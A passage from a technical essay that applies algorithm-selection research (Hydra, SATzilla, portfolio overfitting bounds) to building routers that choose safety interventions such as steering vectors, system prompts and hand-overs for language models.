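5. Retrain the selector on the enlarged set. The selector may drop members that no longer help.
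6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

The second step doesn't penalize a candidate for failing on problems where the selector shouldn't pick it anyway. In the paper's example of why this matters, the current portfolio takes 20 seconds on problems of type A and type B. The last column below applies Hydra's rule, assuming equal numbers of the two types.

| | Type A | Type B | Plain average | Average under Hydra's rule |
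|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 0.1 s | 100 s | 50.05 s | 10.05 s |
| Candidate Y | 100 s | 0.1 s | 50.05 s | 10.05 s |
| Candidate Z | 25 s | 25 s | 25 s | 20 s |

A search guided by the plain average picks Z, which is slower than the existing portfolio on every instance. The portfolio doesn't improve, so each later round picks another solver like Z. Hydra instead picks X and then Y.

On four collections of SAT formulas, the portfolio Hydra built in seven rounds matched or beat a portfolio of 17 strong existing solvers. Later rounds also reversed some earlier choices. On one collection, the selector used the third member of Hydra's portfolio for between 17% and 28% of the training formulas for several rounds, then dropped it in the seventh.

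Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *Hydra-MIP*, applied the method to CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They let the search adjust 74 of its settings and added four configurations per round instead of one. After five rounds, the average running times on test problems were as follows:

| Benchmark | CPLEX default | Best single tuned configuration | Hydra-MIP |
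|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors and auctions | 424 s | 134 s | 48 s |
| The same plus woodpecker conservation | 406 s | 151 s | 112 s |
| Small set of easy problems | 3.77 s | 2.13 s | 1.17 s |
| Mix of five problem families | 156 s | 126 s | 62 s |

Hydra-MIP was 2.52 to 8.83 times as fast as the default, but 1.35 to 2.79 times as fast as the single tuned configuration. Only the second comparison measures the benefit of selection. A builder who compares a router with an untuned system prompt will credit the router with gains that rewording the prompt could have achieved.

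The procedure took 263 to 422 days of processor time per benchmark. On the benchmark with the woodpeckers, the search found nothing useful after the third round. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule. Once the portfolio is strong, most candidates don't beat it on any instance, so they all get the same score, which can't guide the search.

A search over steering layers and strengths could stall in the same way. It would also be prone to the winner's curse, so the builder should retest the winning candidate on fresh replies before adding it.

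### Adding members greedily

When the candidates already exist, there is a simpler rule, which is to start with the default and keep adding whichever candidate rescues the most inputs that still fail. Shihab and colleagues define the complementary coverage of a set S, relative to a default b, as

F(S) = probability that b fails and at least one member of S succeeds

In the invented example, the layer-13 vector is the default. The hand-over works on 10 inputs where the default fails, and the second vector works on one such input, so the hand-over is added to the set first.

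F is monotone, meaning it never falls when the set grows, and submodular, meaning a candidate adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. Kun (2014), in *When Greedy Algorithms Are Good Enough*, explains that finding the best set of a given size is intractable for such functions in general, but that the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

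To prove this, suppose the best set has s members and the greedy set currently covers d less. Adding all s members would close the shortfall, so at least one of them would add at least d/s on its own, and the greedy rule adds an intervention that gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/s of the shortfall. After s steps, at most (1 − 1/s)ˢ of the original shortfall remains, which is less than 1/e.

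The guarantee is pessimistic in practice. In 1,120 tests with eight small language models, Shihab and colleagues found that the greedy set averaged 99.7% of the best possible coverage on the data used to choose it. Its advantage mostly disappeared on new questions. When the task was to add two models to a default, the greedy pair covered more than a random pair in 78% of comparisons on one benchmark and in 50% on another. Many pairs were about equally good.

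Coverage also doesn't ensure that a selector can choose well among the members. Shihab and colleagues had the default and the two added models answer every question and kept the most confident answer. This gained 6 points on a test of common sense but lost 11 on school mathematics. It gained nothing on a test of general knowledge, although an added model was right where the default was wrong on 15% of the questions. A router chooses a model before any answers are generated, but mistaken switches can cancel its gains in the same way. *FlexRouter* (2026), which penalizes similar models when it assembles a set for each question, likewise treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient for choosing a final answer.

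Specialists are particularly hard to use. In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two of the leading routers were right on only 24.6% and 23.2% of 410 questions that at most three of 20 models answered correctly.

Average scores still have some use. Li and colleagues found that an oracle consistently did better selecting among the models with the highest average accuracy than among random sets of the same size. In the tests by Shihab and colleagues, choosing two models by accuracy did at least as well as the greedy rule on three of four benchmarks. An average score seems a reasonable first filter for general-purpose models, but it doesn't show which models are near-duplicates, and it undervalues specialists.

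The decisive test of a candidate intervention is to train the selector with and without it and compare the two selectors on inputs that were not used to choose the portfolio. If the candidate makes no difference, it is better to leave it out, because a larger portfolio gives the selector more opportunities to overfit.

### Applying this to interventions

The scores stored when estimating the oracle gap already form the table a builder needs, with one row per input, one column per intervention and an average score in each cell. Every cell should be filled, even where an intervention seems unsuitable for the input, because measuring an intervention's marginal contribution means comparing it with the others on the same inputs.

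*RealControlBench* (2026) offers a starting list of eight columns. Two are the unmodified model and an instruction in the prompt. The other six change the model's internal activations, and five of these differ mainly in how they find the direction to add. For example, one takes it from the weights of a classifier trained to tell positive and negative examples apart. Different methods can produce similar effects, so these columns may include substitutes for one another.

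Prompts and vectors are less likely to be full substitutes. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best steering method outperformed prompting at producing personality traits in all three models tested. But simple steering interventions trained to imitate a prompt's effect barely got better at it for several types of instruction. These differences are between kinds of task, so a builder still has to check whether they hold between individual inputs.

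Xu and colleagues looked for solvers that could substitute for one another by correlating the running times of every pair and looking for clusters. With interventions, it helps to subtract each input's average score first, so that shared difficulty doesn't make two quite different interventions look alike. It also helps to split one intervention's runs in half and correlate the scores of the halves. If the scores of two interventions correlate about as strongly as those halves do, they give no reason to keep both interventions. The builder can then remove each cluster as a whole to see what it contributes, and keep the member that takes the fewest resources to run or is best understood.

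A simple count of disagreements is less informative. In a pilot study by Shihab and colleagues, pairs of models disagreed on 51% of questions in one benchmark, where the oracle gap was 10 points, and on 46% in another, where the gap was 26 points. A weak member disagrees with a strong one mostly by failing where the strong one succeeds, and those disagreements don't help a selector.

For safety, the table should record the severity of each failure as well as whether one occurred. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, a hand-over beats every other member on only five, but on each of those it prevents a failure that the operator scores at 100 points. A second system prompt is the best member on 200 inputs, by one point each. The prompt wins 40 times as often, but the hand-over has the larger marginal contribution, at 0.5 points per input compared with 0.2.

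An estimate based on five inputs is unreliable, because another sample of 1,000 might well contain two such inputs or eight. The builder can get a better estimate by deliberately collecting dangerous inputs, scoring them separately and weighting the result by how common they are in real traffic. The hand-over is worth including only if the selector can recognize enough of these inputs without switching too often on harmless ones.

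Hydra's scoring rule needs another change because it doesn't account for how badly a candidate does on inputs where the selector shouldn't choose it. With solvers, the worst outcome of a wrong choice is a timeout. But a steering vector that reduces flattery might also weaken refusals, and a selector that mistakenly applied it to a dangerous request could cause harm. Before admitting a candidate, the builder should look at its worst results across the whole table, including on inputs it is never meant to handle.

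## Designing the features the selector sees

A selector gives two inputs with identical features the same intervention, even if one is harmless and the other dangerous. A good feature separates inputs that need different interventions from the portfolio, and improves the choice enough to justify the computation it requires.

### SATzilla's 48 features

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008), in *SATzilla*, describe the version of the selector that entered the 2007 SAT competition. Its 48 features fall into these groups:

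| Group | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | Numbers of variables and clauses, and their ratio |
| Graph structure | 14 | How variables and clauses connect, such as how many clauses a typical variable appears in |
| Balance | 10 | How often variables appear plain rather than negated, and how many clauses are very short |
| Closeness to Horn form | 6 | The share of clauses with at most one un-negated variable (a formula made only of these is easy) |
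| Tree-search probe | 7 | How many assignments follow automatically at set depths of a search, and how big the search tree seems to be |
| Local-search probes | 8 | How quickly two local-search solvers improve on an initial guess, and where they get stuck |

The first four groups come from reading the formula. The last two are probing features, which come from briefly running a solver on the formula and recording what happens. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) explain in *ASlib* that probing usually takes more computing time than reading but can be more informative. On randomly generated formulas, SATzilla's features took 3.01 seconds on average, and three one-second probes took up nearly all of that time.

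Reading a huge formula can also be slow. On industrial formulas, computing the features took 14.4 seconds on average, even with a 60-second limit that the team had to enforce on 19% of them. Without that limit, some would have taken 1,200 seconds, the whole time allowed for solving. The team had already dropped the slowest groups from an earlier set of 84 features, including those based on a graph of how clauses conflict. Bischl and colleagues list computing times for a later version that restored the clause graph. On one collection of random formulas, 14 basic features took less than a hundredth of a second, while the ten clause-graph features averaged 8.79 seconds when they worked and failed on 37% of the formulas.

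According to Xu and colleagues, finding good features generally takes a domain expert, but SATzilla automated narrowing down the candidates. It started with no features and repeatedly added whichever one most reduced the prediction error on held-out formulas. It then ran the same procedure with products of pairs of features included.

### What happens before and after the features

Features are only one step in SATzilla. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *SATzilla2012*, give the full sequence for a new formula:

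1. Count the variables and clauses, and predict from these whether the other features will take more than 90 seconds. If so, run the backup solver and skip the remaining steps.
2. Run the pre-solvers, each for a short fixed time, and stop if one of them solves the formula.
3. Compute the features. If this fails, run the backup solver.
4. For every pair of solvers, predict which will do better, and run the solver with the most votes.
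5. If that solver crashes, run the runner-up, and if that fails too, run the backup solver.

The pre-solvers solve easy formulas without wasting time on computing their features. In the 2007 version, running one solver for five seconds and another for two solved about 63% of the random formulas. This adds those seconds to the time spent on every remaining formula, but it lets the selector's models train on hard formulas only.

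This step has no direct counterpart for language models. Anyone can quickly verify a satisfying assignment that a solver finds, but a model's reply comes with no such proof, so an operator who first tried an intervention that takes little compute would need a judge to examine every reply.

The backup solver carries over more easily. On a mixed collection of formulas, the best fixed solver, March_dl04, solved 73%, while Eureka solved 57%. But Eureka did best on the formulas that the pre-solvers couldn't solve and whose features couldn't be computed, so the team made it the backup. Missing features are informative because they tend to mean that a formula is very large. In a later version for industrial formulas, the backup received 29% of those left after pre-solving and solved 88.5% of them.

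An intervention router may fail to get usable features from very long conversations, files that its feature extractor can't open, or messages in languages that the extractor handles badly. The builder should choose the default intervention for these inputs by scoring every intervention on them, because the best fixed intervention overall may work poorly there. The default also has to cope with hostile inputs, because a user who finds that an overlong message makes the extractor time out can trigger the default on purpose.

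### SATzilla's results, and how much the features explain

In 2007, when more than 30 solvers competed, SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. In 2009, it won three golds and two other medals. In the team's own tests on the mixed collection, it averaged 159 seconds, including the time to compute features, while the best fixed solver averaged 389 seconds.

In 2011 the SATzilla team stayed out of the main contest to avoid discouraging new solver designs. Xu and colleagues built selectors from that year's entrants and compared them with the gold medallists by the number of formulas solved. The selectors closed 90% of the gap between the gold medallist and the virtual best solver on random formulas, 53% on hand-crafted ones and 28% on industrial ones. The comparison favours SATzilla somewhat, because it had training data and solvers that the competing portfolios lacked.

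Features also took longest to compute for industrial formulas. The 2011 version computed 115 features, which took an average of 31 seconds for random formulas and 159 for industrial ones, out of 5,000 allowed. But most solvers for industrial formulas have similar designs and tend to fail together, so the features alone don't explain the weaker result.

It is hard to say which feature groups led to the medals. In a preliminary experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the local-search features and solvers together, and overall performance fell significantly. Including both helped a lot on random formulas and a little on industrial ones, but hurt on hand-crafted ones. Because both were removed at once, the experiment can't separate their effects. A later paper, *SAT Feature Analysis for Machine Learning Classification Tasks*, still describes the relevance of many proposed SAT features as unclear.

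### Large and small feature sets

Amadini, Gabbrielli and Mauro (2013), in *An Enhanced Features Extractor for a Portfolio of Constraint Solvers*, compared their extractor's 155 features with an older extractor's 36 on constraint problems, a broader class than SAT in which variables can take more than two values. They trained four kinds of selector on each set, with portfolios of two to eleven solvers. Selectors using the larger set solved 1.25% more problems on average, with results ranging from 1.03% fewer to 6.87% more.

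So quadrupling the number of features helped little on average. Removing features didn't help much either. Amadini and colleagues tried several standard methods for picking a subset, and every improvement was below 1%. But they cite other work in which filtering features helped considerably, and they found that different features mattered for different selectors.

Rescaling the features made more difference. Putting every feature on a scale from −1 to 1 let one selector solve 3% to 5% more problems. That selector looks up the most similar past problems, and its measure of similarity depends on the scale of each feature. A feature that runs into the millions, such as a count of constraints, will outweigh a ratio between 0 and 1. A prompt's length in characters could outweigh a harm score in the same way.

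Eight of the 155 features came from running a solver called Gecode for two seconds. Sometimes this run solves the problem, which leaves nothing to select, so Amadini and colleagues excluded those problems from their tests. Extraction took less than 7 seconds for half of the problems, but a minority were so large that the average was 76 seconds. A builder should check the slowest inputs as well as the typical one before promising users a response time.

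Features that are quick to compute are sometimes enough. *New CNF Features and Formula Classification* (Alfonso and Manthey, 2014) presents features for choosing a solver's settings. On large industrial formulas, these features take much less time to compute than SATzilla's.

Features can also become outdated as the inputs change. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) ran the 2012 extractor on formulas from the 2023 SAT competition, which are larger than those of a decade earlier. Given three minutes per feature group, it failed to produce even its preliminary features for more than a fifth of the formulas. One reason was that it computed four groups together, so one slow group could make it lose all four. With an updated extractor, selectors closed up to 15 times as much of the gap to the oracle as with the old one, which probably means that the old features were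 closing very little of it.

An operator's traffic can change much faster than SAT formulas do. It seems sensible to compute each feature group separately, with its own time limit, and to track how often each computation fails.

### What a router can measure about a prompt

Prompts have no standard feature set, but the candidates fall into five types.

| Feature type | Cost per input | What it can miss |
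|---|---|---|
| Surface properties, such as length, language, number of turns and presence of code | Almost nothing | The meaning of the request |
| Task label, such as "medical question" | One call to a classifier or language model | Differences between requests with the same label |
| Text embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together | One pass through a small model | A small change in wording that changes the risk |
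| The model's own activations while it processes the prompt | Little, if the same model then answers | Kinds of harm that were absent from the training data |
| A partial answer | The time to generate the opening, and the waste if the router discards it | Harm that appears later in the reply |

Surface properties of the input are worth including because they take very little compute to extract, but users can easily change them without changing the request, for example by pasting in some code or switching language.

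**A task label** usually comes from another model. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), which studies how software agents choose tools for a user, classifies each query into one of ten domains with one extra prompt. Every selector in the comparison that needs a domain gets this inferred label instead of the true one. This is the right way to test them, because a deployed router will only have the inferred label.

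SATzilla's results show why relying on predicted labels is risky. It predicted whether each formula was satisfiable, with 94% accuracy on random formulas but only 70% on hand-crafted ones. It used the predicted probability to weight two models of running time, because choosing one model from the prediction alone would have ignored how much a wrong choice could hurt performance. A later general-purpose version also had to infer the type of formula. It solved 88.0% of the hand-crafted formulas, compared with 95.6% for a version built only for them, and Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak classifier. An intervention router can likewise keep the label's probability as a feature. A message that is 60% likely to be fiction and 40% likely to be a real plan shouldn't automatically get the intervention meant for fiction.

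**A text embedding** carries much more detail than a label, but a selector trained on a few hundred inputs can't learn to use all of it. Routers often learn only coarse patterns, such as the type of task. The encoder is also a design choice, and Gadgil and colleagues tested that choice for picking steering layers.

**Activations** take almost no extra computation to obtain when the model that processes the prompt also answers it. If the router sends the request to another model, that processing is wasted, and an operator who reaches the model only through a company's interface usually can't obtain activations at all. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues) uses activations to decide what to steer. It first decomposes them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation pattern with a few active features out of many. From examples of preferred and rejected replies, it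 then learns which features to adjust while the model writes, given the features found in the prompt. This improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, for models from two families.

Activations may not contain a single general sign of danger. *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives some evidence of this, although it studies models that generate images from text. It locates the region that each of seven unsafe categories occupies in a model's internal space. The unsafe categories were no more alike than unrelated harmless ones, whereas different breeds of dog did share structure. A region fitted to six of the categories captured the seventh unevenly, and the regions also depended on which example words were used to fit them. A router trained to detect violence and self-harm may therefore miss fraud. The builder can check for this by leaving each category out of training in turn and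 testing the router on it.

**A partial answer** is the nearest equivalent of a solver probe. The model starts replying under the default, and the router uses the first sentences to decide whether to switch. *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* presents a method that keeps choosing throughout the reply. It stores pairs of generated text and steering vectors. For each chunk, it looks up the stored text most similar to what the model has just written and computes a new vector. The method outperformed strong baselines on several tasks, including safety. Users often see a reply as the model writes it, so the router must either hold back the opening or risk retracting it.

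Whatever features a selector uses, its builder should compare it with one that uses none. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) made this comparison for selectors that choose how to rewrite a question before a language model answers it. The selectors are bandits, which learn by trying one option at a time and observing only that option's result. On a multiple-choice test, the best bandit that saw the question's features scored 88.8%, and the best one without features scored 88.7%. Both were about 8 points above the baseline, so nearly all of the gain came from rewriting the questions. For another type of bandit, adding the features lowered the score from 88.7% to 85.2%.

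The bandits with features did vary their choices more. The rewrite they chose most often made up 25% to 30% of trials on a typical dataset, compared with 40% to 60% for bandits without features. A router that sends different inputs to different interventions can appear to work while gaining almost nothing.

### Close in meaning, far apart in risk

A parent might ask what dose of paracetamol is safe for a small child, and someone else might ask what dose would be fatal. The two questions share a topic and nearly all their words, so most embeddings will place them close together. A selector that treats inputs with similar embeddings alike will probably choose the same intervention for both.

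The problem is easy to see in a selector that predicts an intervention's cost as a weighted sum of features, ĉ(x) = w · x. For two prompts with features x and x′, the predictions can differ by at most

|ĉ(x) − ĉ(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the prompts. Suppose the true costs differ by 9 on a scale of 10 and the embeddings are 0.1 apart. The weights then need a length of at least 90. Standard training methods, including the ridge regression in the 2007 SATzilla, penalize large weights because they make predictions unstable. Unless the training data contain many such pairs, the model will fit the common inputs and predict similar costs for both questions.

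A feature that measures risk directly makes the task easier. If a harm classifier gives the two questions scores that differ by 0.9, a weight of 10 on that feature is enough. But the classifier has to detect the difference itself, and one that uses the same embedding, with no training on close pairs, will have the same problem.

Ordinary test sets can hide a detector's failure to use part of its input. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examines two public safety benchmarks that pair images with requests. In both, the image alone determines whether a case counts as safe, so a detector could ignore the request and still score perfectly. The researchers also used 198 pairs of cases from a third source. Each pair shows the same image with one safe and one unsafe request, so a detector must use the request to classify both correctly.

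Matched pairs of inputs, which differ in only one detail, are a good test for an intervention selector. *HazardArena* (2026) shows how to build them for robots. In one pair, the robot has to place a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. Everything else stays the same, including the movements required. If the robot completes the safe task and goes ahead with the unsafe one, a lack of skill can't explain the unsafe behavior. For prompts, the builder would change one detail that affects the risk, such as the stated purpose or the user's age, and check that the selector's choice changes when it should. The test should also include pairs that differ only in harmless ways, to catch a selector that switches whenever the wording changes.

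Both members of a pair should go into the same part of the data, training or test. The researchers who built the 198 pairs note that their usual method of assigning cases by the text of the request would have separated the members and destroyed the comparison.

### Pooling data only where safety agrees

A router that learns from feedback will have few scores for each rare kind of prompt. Pooling scores across similar kinds makes the estimates less noisy, but it can also merge a dangerous group of prompts with a harmless one.

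*Online Clustering of Bandits* (2014) developed the basic method, called CLUB, for recommending content to users. If users fall into groups with shared interests, a system can learn one model per group instead of one per user, so each model has more data. CLUB estimates a list of preference weights θ for each user and puts two users in the same group while ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ stays below a threshold. *Adaptive Sample Sharing for Multi Agent Linear Bandits* (2023) notes that someone has to set the scale of that threshold and that groups with similar weights are harder to tell apart.

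CCLUB (Consensus Clustering LinUCB Bandit), a router for system prompts from March 2026, adds a safety requirement. It pools data only where utility and safety both agree. In CLUB's terms, if u stands for the estimated weights for utility and s for those for safety, one way to write the rule is

pool i and j only if ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ ≤ τᵤ and ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖ ≤ τₛ

where τᵤ and τₛ are two separate thresholds.

Suppose a router has 1,000 scored replies to questions about paracetamol, all written under the same permissive system prompt. Of these, 950 answer parents' questions about safe doses, and 98% of those replies are safe. The other 50 answer questions about fatal doses, and only 40% of those are safe. Users in both groups rate the replies as equally helpful, so a rule based on utility alone would pool the groups. The pooled safety rate is 95.1%, and an operator who requires 95% would use the permissive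 prompt for everyone. The joint rule keeps the groups separate, so the operator can see the 40% safety rate. The estimate for the small group is noisier, with a standard error of about 7 points, but still easily precise enough to reject the permissive prompt for that group.

Comparing groups on the sum of the two scores would be weaker than requiring agreement on each score. A group that rates replies as more helpful but receives more unsafe ones could have the same total as a group that is average on both.

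The joint rule still needs enough safety feedback to detect a difference between groups. If 90% of the replies to the smaller group were safe, a sample of 20 would contain about two failures. The larger group, at 98%, would produce two or more failures in 20 replies about 6% of the time, so the groups could easily look alike. The router's starting assumption therefore matters. If it pools groups until the data show a difference, it will treat rare dangerous prompts as ordinary ones while their data are scarce. Keeping the groups separate until there is evidence that they are alike is safer, although the router will learn more slowly.

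CLUB's results show that pooling can hurt performance even when utility is the only concern. On artificial data, *Online Clustering of Bandits* found that CLUB always beat both a single model for all users and a separate model for each user, and that its lead grew when there were fewer groups. On data from Delicious, a bookmarking site whose users had many niche interests, separate models clearly did better. Dangerous requests may resemble the Delicious data, with many small groups that each need different handling.

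## Training the selector and checking for overfitting

To train a selector, the builder adds each input's features to the table of average scores used for choosing the portfolio and fits a rule to it. Several simple fitting methods work about equally well. Checking the rule is harder, because a selector can score well on randomly chosen rows and still fail on new kinds of input.

### Four types of selector

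The builder fits a separate model to predict each intervention's score, where lower is better, and the selector picks the intervention with the lowest prediction. The 2007 SATzilla did this with running times. Kotthoff notes that adding or removing an intervention only means fitting or deleting one model. The predictions can be far off, as long as they rank the interventions correctly. If the true scores are 3 and 4, predictions of 30 and 40 still lead to the right choice.

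**Cost-weighted pairwise voting.** The builder trains one classifier for every pair of interventions to predict which of the two will do better. Inputs on which the two perform very differently count for more in training. For a new input, each classifier votes for one intervention, and the selector picks the one with the most votes. Five interventions need ten classifiers, and twenty need 190. A variant called pairwise regression predicts how much better one intervention will do than the other, then adds up these differences for each intervention.

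**Clustering.** A system called ISAC scales every feature to between −1 and 1 and groups training inputs that have similar features. It then finds the best member for each group. A new input gets the member chosen for the group whose centre is nearest.

**Nearest neighbours.** Nikolić, Marić and Janičić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, form no groups in advance. For each new formula their selector does the following:

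1. Compute 29 features that need only a reading of the formula. This took 0.45 seconds on average.
2. Find the nine training formulas with the most similar features.
3. Add up each solver's running times on those nine, counting a timeout as ten times the limit.
4. Run the solver with the lowest total. If solvers tie, take the one with the lowest total over the whole training set.

The distance between two formulas with features x and y is

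d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| ÷ (√(xᵢyᵢ) + 1)

Dividing by the size of the feature keeps large counts from outweighing small ratios. Nikolić and colleagues chose this measure and the number nine by leaving out each training formula in turn and using the others to select a solver for it. On 1,143 formulas from the 2009 SAT competition, the selector solved 692, compared with 635 for SATzilla and 355 for the best fixed solver. The selection code is about 100 lines long.

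Simple methods also did respectably in the 2015 algorithm selection competition. Lindauer and colleagues added two untuned regression selectors from a standard toolkit. These finished in the middle of the field, and the differences between entries were not significant. A builder can therefore start with whichever type of selector is easiest to inspect. How to treat costs during training deserves more thought than the choice of type.

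### Weighting each input by the cost of a mistake

The list above omits the most obvious method, which is to label each training input with its best intervention and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. But *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) points out that this method treats all wrong selections equally.

Suppose ten training inputs have identical features, so the selector must treat them alike. The losses below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

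| Inputs | System prompt | Hand-over | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary questions | 5 | 12 | 7 each |
| One dangerous question | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Average over all ten | 14.5 | 11.8 | |

The system prompt is the better choice on nine inputs out of ten, so an ordinary classifier picks it and is right 90% of the time. The hand-over is right only 10% of the time but has a lower average loss. Over ten inputs, using the prompt every time adds 90 to the loss of perfect selection, while handing over every time adds 9 × 7 = 63.

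Weighting corrects this. For two interventions a and b, input i gets the weight

wᵢ = |cost of a on i − cost of b on i|

The total weight of the inputs the classifier gets wrong then equals the extra loss from its mistakes. A classifier that minimizes the weighted error picks the hand-over here, by 90 to 63. Inputs on which both interventions do equally well get a weight of zero, so they have no effect.

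A selector with a separate performance model for each member needs no explicit weights, because it predicts average costs of 14.5 for the prompt and 11.8 for the hand-over and picks the lower. This works only if the models predict the cost itself. Builders often take the logarithm of a skewed measure before fitting a model, which makes the predictions more stable. Here, the selector would then in effect compare geometric means, which are 6.7 for the prompt and 11.8 for the hand-over, and would go back to choosing the prompt.

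Comparing ranks has the same effect. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (Tanabe, 2021) tested a clustering selector that gives each group the algorithm with the best average rank. In the example, the prompt's average rank is 1.1 and the hand-over's is 1.9, so this rule would also choose the prompt.

A nearest-neighbour selector can choose the wrong intervention by chance. If one in ten similar inputs is dangerous, a sample of nine neighbours will contain no dangerous inputs 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the selector will then use the prompt. Selecting interventions for rare failures therefore requires a larger neighbourhood than selecting SAT solvers does.

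However, weighting lets a few inputs dominate the training. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is 2.7 for these ten inputs. The choice depends on a single score of 100. If the judge gave that score by mistake and the reply deserved a 5, the selector would hand over ten inputs for no reason. It helps to check the heaviest inputs by hand and collect more like them. If the builder collects dangerous inputs at ten times their natural rate, each should get a tenth of its weight in training, or the selector will hand over too often.

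### Why a large portfolio overfits

A selector overfits when it does well on its training inputs by fitting accidents in them. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2021), in *Generalization in Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selection*, proved how large the difference between training and future performance can be when a builder uses the same data to choose both the portfolio and the selector. They call this difference the generalization error. With high probability, for every selector of a given type at once,

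generalization error ≲ H × √((d + κ) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of training inputs, κ is the number of members in the portfolio, H is the range of the performance measure, and ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity d measures how flexible the selector is. It is the largest number of inputs on which selectors of this type can produce every combination of choices when each input has two options.

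For selectors that predict each member's performance as a weighted sum of m features, d grows in proportion to m × κ. With 50 features and five members, that product is 250. Adding five more members doubles it, so the builder needs about twice as many training inputs to keep the same bound. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Clustering selectors scale almost the same way. For decision-tree selectors, the number of leaves replaces the number of features.

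These results describe the worst case, so the formula can't predict the error of a particular router. It does suggest that using a 1,000-number text embedding with a few hundred training inputs is risky unless the builder shrinks the embedding or penalizes large weights.

The proof in the 2020 full version of *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* counts the distinguishable portfolios and the ways to assign inputs to their members. It assumes that the members are settings of one adjustable number, such as a steering strength, and that the score on any one input changes at no more than t settings. With N training inputs, these change points divide the range of settings into at most about Nt intervals, and moving a setting within an interval changes none of the scores. A portfolio of κ settings therefore has at most about (Nt)^κ distinguishable versions. For each version, there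 are at most N^d × κ^(2d) ways to assign the inputs to members.

The product of these counts is a power of N, but N inputs have 2^N possible patterns of success and failure. When N is much larger than d + κ, the selectors can reproduce only a tiny share of those patterns, so a good training result is unlikely to be due to chance. When N is small, they may be able to fit any pattern, including pure noise.

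Balcan and colleagues also proved that the bound can't be improved much, using a selector so simple that d is zero. In their example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a setting ρ succeeds on input z when z ≤ ρ. A fixed rule divides the range into κ equal intervals and assigns each interval to its own member. The builder can set member i to either i/κ or a point half an interval lower. The input z = i/κ succeeds under the higher setting and fails under the lower one. The builder can therefore produce any pattern of successes and failures on these κ inputs, even though the rule that assigns inputs to members never changes.

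An intervention router can have the same structure. Suppose it sends each of 20 topics to its own steering vector, and the builder tunes each vector's strength on a handful of examples. The 20 tuned strengths can overfit even though the routing rule looks too simple to do so. Tuning the strengths on separate data removes this particular problem.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem used CPLEX, the commercial solver that Hydra-MIP also tuned. Balcan and colleagues varied a single setting, ranging from 0 to 1, that controls which variable the solver branches on next, and measured the size of the resulting search tree. The problems were auctions, half with 200 bids on 100 goods and half with 400 bids on 200 goods, each described by 140 features. They greedily chose a portfolio of ten values for the setting using 1,000 problems. They then trained a performance model for each value on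 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 200,000 problems and tested the selectors on 10,000 new ones.

With 200,000 training problems, every increase in the portfolio up to ten settings improved the test results, but training results improved faster, so the gap between them widened. In another run, with up to 20 settings and only 100 or 1,000 training problems, the test results improved up to a certain portfolio size and then got worse. Most people who build routers will have training sets nearer the smaller sizes, because scoring ten interventions once on 200,000 inputs takes two million replies.

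The theorem assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. It doesn't cover attackers or changes in what users ask, so a router can satisfy the bound by a wide margin and still fail after deployment.

### Lucky seeds and lucky splits

Many selectors involve random choices, such as which features each tree in a random forest considers, and the division of the data into training and test sets is usually random too. The organizers of the algorithm selection competition tested every entry on ten divisions of the data in 2015, but used only one in 2017 to save effort.

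Lindauer and colleagues later ran the 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, with 1,500 random seeds on a collection of 100 constraint problems where it had done particularly well. Its official remaining gap on this collection was 0.025, and the chance of a score that good was 0.466%, or about seven in 1,500. With its median score on this collection, one of 11 in the competition, ASAP.v2 would have come third overall, so its win depended on a lucky seed.

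The choice of test set can matter as much. In another 2017 collection, selectors had to choose a machine-learning method for each of 105 datasets. Lindauer and colleagues trained a simple random forest selector on this collection and tested it on 100 randomly drawn test sets, each a third of the data. On half of them it closed at most 10% of the gap between the best fixed method and the oracle, and on 18% it did worse than the best fixed method. On the official test set it closed 32.5%, more than any competitor, so that result alone would have made the selector look considerably better than it was.

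Tanabe repeated an entire selection procedure 31 times on numerical optimization problems and measured the number of evaluations needed to reach a target, relative to the best solver in the portfolio. In one setting with ten variables, the average ranged from 7.10 in the best run to 542.62 in the worst. Most of this variation came from hard functions on which the wrong solver failed outright, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a selector performs when its mistakes are severe.

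Extra tuning does not replace these checks. AutoFolio is a system that searches over types of selector and their settings. When Lindauer and colleagues gave it 48 hours per collection instead of 12, its average remaining gap fell only from 0.390 to 0.375. ASAP.v2 won with the default settings of its random forest, and its refined successor, ASAP.v3, scored slightly worse. Lindauer and colleagues still expect tuning to help newer selectors. But each extra configuration a builder tries on the same validation data raises the chance of finding one that fits that data by luck.

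### Testing on unseen families

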